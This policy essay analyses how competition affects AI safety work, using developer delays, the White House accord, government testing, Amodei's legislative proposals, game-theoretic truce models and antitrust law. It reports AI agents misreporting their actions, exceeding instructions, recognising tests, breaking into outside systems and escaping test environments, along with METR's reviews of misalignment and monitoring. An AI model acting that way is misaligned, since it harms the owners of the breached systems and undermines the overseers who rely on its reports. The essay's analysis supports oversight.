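Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, a more recent class of models, is stronger evidence. It had the first Mythos model in February 2026, but until June it offered these models only to selected partners, who used them to find and fix security flaws. Amodei explained that the company wanted better safeguards against cyberattacks before a wider release, and estimated that the wait had used up much of its lead of several months. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in which Mowshowitz reprints these remarks, accepts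 that Anthropic has made sacrifices for safety, but adds that in several cases other considerations forced those choices. A chip shortage could have been one of them, since Anthropic agreed that spring to rent an entire data centre from xAI.

In the same remarks, Amodei described a commercial disadvantage that continues after release. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are so strict that they also block many harmless questions from biologists, and some competitors advertise their more permissive models. Customers notice when a filter wrongly blocks a question but don't see the attacks it prevents, so competition discourages this kind of safety effort. Anthropic has kept the filters anyway.

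In September 2026, OpenAI also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In tests, the model misreported what it had done and took actions beyond its instructions more often than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there’s a trade-off," as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

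OpenAI cancelled the model despite competitive pressure to release it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched a new model the same day, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. But OpenAI also had legal and political reasons for caution. Its agents had broken into outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI.

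Customers also had reason to dislike the model, since a business that lets an AI agent work on its files doesn't want one that exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did. The cancellation is therefore good evidence that a developer will accept a delay to fix faults its customers would notice, but weaker evidence that it would do the same for dangers that affect only other people.

OpenAI also paused training on some of its capable models while it strengthened its safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI kept the base model behind Astra for future versions. OpenAI therefore did not lose all the compute it had used.

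### The six-week training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its models' alignment and protect their weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial, because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

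The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. The delay applies only to pre-training, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026).

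Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. In the AI Futures Project's model, if Anthropic kept to these repeated waits throughout a period of very rapid progress, they would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

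These estimates measure only lost time. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights harder to steal, the better security could be useful for years, even if dangerous capabilities are delayed by only three days. EconoTimes reports that the company is moving technical staff to this kind of work, which would increase its safety effort. To judge the size of the increase, outsiders would need to know how many people moved and for how long.

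The delay is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would use the chips for post-training in the meantime, as it might have done anyway.

Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October before its shares began trading, described a delay of more than a month and listed it among the risks to investors. Because a false statement there could have led to lawsuits, Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay to improve its image a month later, though the company still had reason to draw attention to it.

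Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI. The rise is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay, because an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy them. It therefore gives little support to the idea that investors were rewarding caution and that pressure from financial markets may be weaker than people assume.

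The revised policy requires a delay only while Anthropic thinks it has a significant lead. When Anthropic delayed, either it believed it had such a lead or it did more than the policy required. If the company was able to wait because of its lead, the delay fits the theory that competition limits caution, and closer competition might have prevented it.

### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that a careful developer can use competition to improve safety at other companies, and calls this a "race to the top". In the 30 November essay, Amodei described how it works in hiring. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some candidates choose the company because of it, and Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, Amodei wrote, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can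 have a similar effect.

Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar ones. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. OpenAI soon made the same commitment, as the newsletter writer Alberto Romero describes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

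Neither example shows that hiring caused the change. Governments were also asking for safety policies, and by 2024 many companies had promised to write one. The evaluators came after months of hacking incidents and threats of regulation, which gave OpenAI other reasons to seem open. Amodei's account so far rests mainly on the experience of one chief executive, though a survey of candidates who turned down job offers could test it. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice influenced them, which would give other companies a false impression.

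A practice can also weaken as it spreads. Mowshowitz reports that the companies are giving evaluators some access, but less than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Weaker practices can spread too. Anthropic widened its competitor clause in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their own within the next six months. The activist Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for being the first company to write a second, weaker safety framework to satisfy California's law, which other companies could also copy.

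Customers gave Anthropic some support in early 2026 when it refused the Pentagon's demands over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the refusal. Those issues are easy for the public to understand, but people seem less likely to switch chatbots because a company spent an extra month testing for a rare fault.

A more basic objection is that Anthropic must compete on capability to lead on safety. Amodei maintains that the strategy works far better for a company at the frontier. But staying there means releasing strong models, which pushes others to hurry. A commenter in *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* guesses that Anthropic's presence makes OpenAI release products with slightly less care. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti,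 2025), the commentator Liron Shapira argues that a company known for safety makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build dangerous AI.

Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post defends the strategy as a bet. Suppose Anthropic sees an 80 per cent chance that things go well if it leads and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. By that estimate, stopping alone would make the world less safe. The argument is valid, but every developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can use it, and they can't all be right. It also leaves out the possibility that the race itself lowers both probabilities.

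The race to the top and the race to the bottom can happen at the same time. Companies can copy a visible practice, such as publishing a safety policy, while cutting work that outsiders can't see. It therefore matters how much outsiders can check.

### What evaluators and ratings can show

Anthropic has given evaluators more to work with than most companies have, so its case shows roughly how much outside checks can currently do. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

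Another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, came out in October and covered the risk that Anthropic's models might pursue aims of their own in important settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

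The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not inspect its systems. Examples omitted from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but asked only for minor changes. The review shows that a few extra pages can change an expert's opinion of a company, and that the public report gave readers too favourable a picture of Anthropic's monitoring.

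For its next assessment, METR got more access, with about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR attributed much of this to help from AI. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

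Together, the two assessments are worrying, because if Anthropic's models were safe mainly due to their limited abilities, faster progress would erode that safety sooner. But the findings don't establish how much of the speed came from competition, since a developer with no rivals would also use AI to speed up its work if it could.

Because developers decide whom to invite, METR could face the same pressure to be lenient as the garages in New York. METR accepts no payment from the companies, but they give it free use of their models. It has published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic and still received more access afterwards, which is reassuring. However, a developer with more to hide could choose not to invite METR, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving its more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

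In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute published safety grades for eight AI companies. A panel of experts assigned the grades based on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies got grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control over very advanced AI.

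The ranking depends on what the raters measure. In July 2025 the institute placed Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk, put Meta slightly ahead. Companies can also improve their grades by publishing more, even if their models don't become safer. Anthropic and OpenAI, which face the strongest competition at the frontier, got the best grades, but more likely because their founders and early staff cared about AI risk than because competition improves safety.

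### Separating competition from other causes

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stating that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They are well placed to know, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. But the signatories wanted governments to prepare ways of slowing everyone down, and competition is a more comfortable explanation for haste than ambition or carelessness. The letter is good evidence that people inside these companies feel the pressure, but it can't show how many days of testing the companies have cut because of it.

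The known cases can't show how competition affects safety. All frontier developers have faced strong competition since ChatGPT appeared, so there is no similar company without rivals to compare them with. Models, tests and laws have also changed over the same years, which makes the effect of competition hard to isolate. The cases are a biased sample too, because outsiders hear about haste when an employee complains and about restraint when a company wants credit. The sample leaves out tests that managers quietly dropped and delays that companies didn't disclose.

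A useful record would give, for every major model, the planned and actual length of each safety test, the people and compute assigned to it, and every change to the release date. Researchers could then compare the weeks after a rival's unexpected launch with other times. If developers cut short tests already under way only in those weeks, competition would be the most likely cause. The banking studies made a similar comparison, using the dates when states opened their borders to out-of-state banks.

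Even with such a record, small effects would be hard to find. Suppose researchers had data on 60 releases, half of them soon after a surprise, and testing time typically varied by 10 days for other reasons. They could reliably detect only a difference of about seven days or more, so a two-day cut in every test could go unnoticed for years. They would also need to know what any skipped tests would have covered, because skipping a duplicate matters much less than skipping the only test for a dangerous ability.

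The companies already have some of this information. Their evaluators could record the planned and actual dates and publish them a year later, when competitors would have little use for them. Internal records also allowed the House committee that investigated the Boeing 737 MAX to link design decisions to competition with Airbus. Courts can demand documents too, so a lawsuit such as Florida's might produce similar evidence about AI.

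## Rules and agreements that ease competitive pressure

Governments can already work out which measures would give developers less reason to hurry, even without better records of how much competition reduces safety work. In the two-developer game with a loss of 100, a developer gains 30 by being fast if its rival is careful and 45 if its rival is fast. A rule that fined either developer more than 45 for being fast would therefore make being careful the better choice whatever its rival did. If inspectors noticed only half of the violations, the fine would have to exceed 90, and without inspectors no fine would be large enough.

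Liability also penalizes haste, but only after someone has been harmed. It makes a developer take harm to others into account, up to the amount the company can pay, though rivals may still rush to take each other's customers. Audits work indirectly, by showing customers, courts and regulators whether a developer has kept its promises. Verified pacing limits the speed of development directly, and it needs the most intrusive checks because much of the work happens inside companies long before a release.

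### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments.

The accord has four layers of controls and audits. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and makes sure the models don't hack other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that managers fix any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

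Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor or test method, so each company can choose its own evaluator. This creates the same temptation toward leniency as letting New York drivers choose the garage that inspects their cars. The auditors report to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish their findings, so customers will have trouble telling a demanding audit from an easy one.

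The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text, quoted at length in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, mentions only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The accord also doesn't limit speed, which is why the race continues unchanged in Gan's model. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start".

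The accord could still have some effect. Anthropic had already promised outside evaluators more access than the accord requires, so companies such as xAI and Meta, which had lower safety grades, have to do more to comply. An auditor's written warning might also become evidence in court if a board ignored it and someone was later harmed. That would make liability a stronger deterrent, but only for harms that leave a victim able to sue.

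### Government testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Unlike an auditor that the developer hires, government testers don't depend on the developer for business, and they may know classified details about weapons or cyberattacks.

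In August 2026 the leading companies also accepted a voluntary review in which officials can examine a model for up to 30 days before release. The government has not published the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) pieces them together from reports and people familiar with the process. The review reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a risk to national security, but officials have not clearly defined either condition. Keeping the tests secret is sensible, because developers could otherwise tune their models to pass, but it is harder to see why the public shouldn't know which models the government reviews.

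During the review, the developer's own staff would reportedly have only limited access to the model. Without that limit, the company could still gain an advantage by using the unreleased model to speed up its research.

A voluntary review puts a careful developer at a disadvantage, because the developer may wait 30 days while a rival skips the review. If every developer had to wait, none would fall behind its rivals because of the review. Customers might prefer models that the government has examined, which would offset some of the delay, but the developer can't count on this.

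Tests may also fail to give a clear answer. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes safety tests in which OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. A law on testing therefore has to settle who bears the burden of proof. An inconclusive test leads to a release if the government must show that a model is dangerous, but to a delay if the developer must show that it is safe, as aircraft makers must.

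### Amodei's proposals for legislation

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) proposes that Congress regulate AI the way it regulates aviation. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. These testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model's release if the risks were unacceptable.

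Amodei's essay of 30 November, which also announced Anthropic's training delay, went further. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier developers. They would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release. Regulators could also block training and internal use. Every frontier developer would have to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Developers would have to wait before using a new model to work on its successor, and could not pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. The essay gives no values for these levels.

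| | Binding? | Who tests? | What can the government block? | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Auditors the company chooses | Nothing | None |
| August 2026 review | No | Officials | Nothing, as far as is known | Up to 30 days before release |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Yes | Officials or authorised evaluators | Release | None |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Yes | Officials or licensed evaluators | Release, training and internal use | A wait of 60 to 90 days, plus capability limits |

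The wait would initially last 60 to 90 days, and an expert agency could extend it. During that time, the developer could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. If a developer finished such a model every six months, a 90-day wait would leave its capability researchers using the older model half the time. If it finished one every three months, they would always be a generation behind. The rule would hardly affect a slow developer but would become more restrictive the faster a developer moved, which would be useful if AI begins to speed up its own development.

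The wait would also be easy to evade. A developer could divide one large improvement into several small ones, none of which counted as "much more capable", or describe capability research as safety work. To enforce the wait, the evaluators inside the company would need enough access to see what each model was working on.

Mowshowitz doubts that the audits would be strict enough. He supports mandatory risk reports but can't see how to write a requirement that a company like xAI or Meta would find hard to game. Others want a ban instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would remove the reward for building such AI as well as limit the pace of development, but it too would need someone to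 decide which models it covered.

Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation. Developers would be liable for harm when they failed to take reasonable care, even if they had obeyed the new law. Reasonable care is a weak standard in a race if courts judge it by what other developers do, because competition may have made them all less careful. American judges need not accept common practice as a defence. In 1932 an appeals court found a tugboat company at fault for having no working radios on its boats, although most of its competitors had none either. Minimum duties in a statute would give judges a firmer standard than industry practice.

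### How restraint can sustain itself

Without a law, developers may still restrain each other if they expect to compete for a long time. Suppose the two-developer game repeats with each generation of models, and each developer is careful until the other is fast, then fast in every later round. Let δ be the weight a developer gives the next round relative to the present one. A developer gets 50 per round while both are careful, but if it switches to being fast, it gets 80 once and 35 in every later round. Staying careful is at least as good if 50 ≥ 80(1 − δ) + 35δ, or δ ≥ 2/3.

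If the rival takes k rounds to notice, the cheat collects 80 in each round until then, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 2/3. With a delay of three rounds, δ has to be at least 0.87. The truce also fails if developers think the next generation of models will settle the race for good, because they would expect no later rounds in which a rival could retaliate.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model developers that can change speed at any time, and find two thresholds for the rate of disaster. The simplest case, a constant rate λ, shows where these thresholds come from. If both developers race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow at g(α − β). Restraint therefore lowers their profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β) but removes a disaster rate of λ. Below the lower threshold, even a perfectly enforced truce would leave both worse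 off. Society might still want them to slow down, because the model includes only the developers' profits.

The upper limit is (1 − g)α, the growth that a developer far ahead gives up by slowing to the speed of safety research. Its rival's progress harms it equally whether or not it slows. When λ is above this limit, the leader prefers to hold back even if the rival never does. A truce could matter most when λ is between the two limits, where either racing or pacing can last.

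In the paper's pacing strategy, a developer that is behind always races, while the leader may pause until its rival or safety research catches up. A rival can therefore gain ground without breaking the truce, even if the leader cites that progress as a reason to speed up. More spending on safety research helps only up to a point. If the danger rises in proportion to AI's lead over safety research, racing remains a possible outcome even when that research moves almost as fast as the developers can.

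Like the delay of k rounds, hidden models threaten this kind of truce by letting a developer build a lead before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model creates neither profit nor danger until its release. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 contradicts this. About 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test, and roughly 95 per cent of them were running an unreleased research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Developers also use unreleased models in their own research. Secrecy may therefore be more dangerous than Fudenberg and Koh's model implies.

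For this reason, Amodei's September plan for slower development began with evaluators inside each company. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the argument that these evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. But the checks can support a truce only if rivals learn the results. Under the accord, the auditor reports only to the company's own board, so the other companies remain as uncertain as before.

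### Which safety agreements are lawful

Instead of watching one another, developers could try to reach an explicit agreement, but American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. In September 2026, days after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower development, a private lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

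The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts assess most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm, but they condemn some, such as price fixing, without considering any benefits. Holland & Knight warn that courts could treat an agreement to slow AI development the same way as price fixing, because it restricts output. A 1978 Supreme Court decision makes it difficult to defend such an agreement on safety grounds. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept the argument that competition itself was unreasonable, which is very close to the argument for an AI slowdown.

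The table shows roughly where the risks lie, but the result in any real case would depend on the details. It is based on Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* and Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026).

| Agreement between competitors | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Sharing reports of attacks, flaws and accidents | Low, if they leave out prices and business plans |
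| Testing each other's released models | Fairly low |
| Testing each other's unreleased models | Less certain, because it may reveal capabilities and launch dates |
| Setting a common safety standard | Depends on its effect on competition and on outsiders |
| Pausing together when a model passes a danger threshold | High |
| Agreeing on release dates or limits on training | High |

The agreements that would do most to slow a race also carry the most legal risk. Felstead suggests that legal fears may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in a joint exercise in 2025.

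Felstead proposes several remedies. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to permit temporary, reviewable pauses tied to a specific danger. The act guarantees the rule of reason for joint research but excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could also copy the exemption that since 2015 has covered companies sharing information about cyberattacks. The enforcement agencies could restore the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, or review individual plans in advance.

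AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Amodei had publicly called for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, but OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Officials have been sceptical, though the Justice Department has offered to meet developers and is considering guidance. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition.

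Guidance explains how the agencies intend to act, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs like those in the September lawsuit. It also may not last. The Justice Department reopened its advance-review programme in July 2026 and four weeks later withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*).

American law allows a company to slow down because it sees that a competitor has done so, as long as the two have made no agreement, so a truce based on observation needs less legal protection. Independent evaluators could make such a truce possible without private talks between competitors by publishing the same findings for everyone. A legal limit on speed would avoid most of the problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than a pact with its rivals. An antitrust exemption is therefore easiest to justify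 as a temporary measure while Congress works on a law, and it should cover pauses for specific dangers rather than the general pace of development.

### What safety rules cost small developers

Smaller companies suspect that the leaders want rules to protect themselves from competition. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he becomes wary when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together.

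The August review shows how this can happen unintentionally. Nolan reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing on the rules, and the government keeps secret which "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models. Open-weight models appear to be excluded, which saves their makers a delay but may push customers towards closed models that seem to have official approval.

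Many compliance costs are the same whatever a company's size. If tests, reports and an outside evaluator cost $10 million a year, that is 2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 50 per cent for one that earns $20 million.

Rules can exempt small developers by setting thresholds. Anthropic's June framework would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The first version of Apertus would be exempt on compute alone, because its 6 million GPU-hours come to about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming 300 trillion operations a second. At the same rate, Sarvam AI's 18 million hours could take a single model to about 1.9 × 10²⁵, but a start-up of its size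 would presumably still be exempt because of its income and spending.

These thresholds largely address the concern that the proposal would crush start-ups. But a mid-sized challenger just above the line would have to meet the same duties as Google, and a small company may one day train a dangerous model cheaply enough to be exempt. Anthropic proposes to review the criteria every year and eventually base them on capability. That would be better for safety, but a developer would then have to test its model just to learn whether the rules applied. A short free test for everyone, with full duties only for developers whose models had alarming results, would keep most of the benefit of an exemption.

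Shared evaluation services could provide such a test. A public body would develop the tests once and run them for many developers, who would no longer need their own specialists in biological weapons or cyberattacks. A shared service would also stop developers from seeking out a lenient evaluator. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* suggests that developers pool compute for safety work, partly because this would support smaller ones. But if the large companies ran the service, they would see their challengers' unreleased models and could influence the standard. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's forum for sharing safety information, lists only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. A public body such as CAISI would be a better host, although any risk its tests missed would then be missed for every developer.

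Governments could also pay small developers' compliance costs directly. Paying ten developers $10 million each would cost $100 million a year, about 14 times the annual budget of NAIRR's operations centre, so a shared service looks like better value. A grant for tests pays only for safety, whereas a developer can use cheap compute to go faster. But a grant doesn't make up for the time a review takes. A start-up with six months of cash uses a sixth of it during a 30-day review. Small developers would gain more from a guaranteed place near the front of the review queue.

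### How far China limits domestic rules

An American rule can't make Chinese developers slow down, and Trump has rejected a pause, saying the United States must keep its lead. That lead is short by some measures, so a complete halt of about three months might erase it.

Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait is much less restrictive than a halt, because a developer could still sell the new model, use it for safety work and continue its research with the older one. Amodei would combine the wait with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres, so that slower American progress would not give China the lead. These measures could not sustain a long pause without some agreement with China, and it becomes less certain how quickly China would catch up as the delay gets longer.

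The objection is much weaker for rules that take little time to follow. Incident reports and audits during training need not delay a model, and better protection against theft would help keep the lead that opponents of regulation want to defend.
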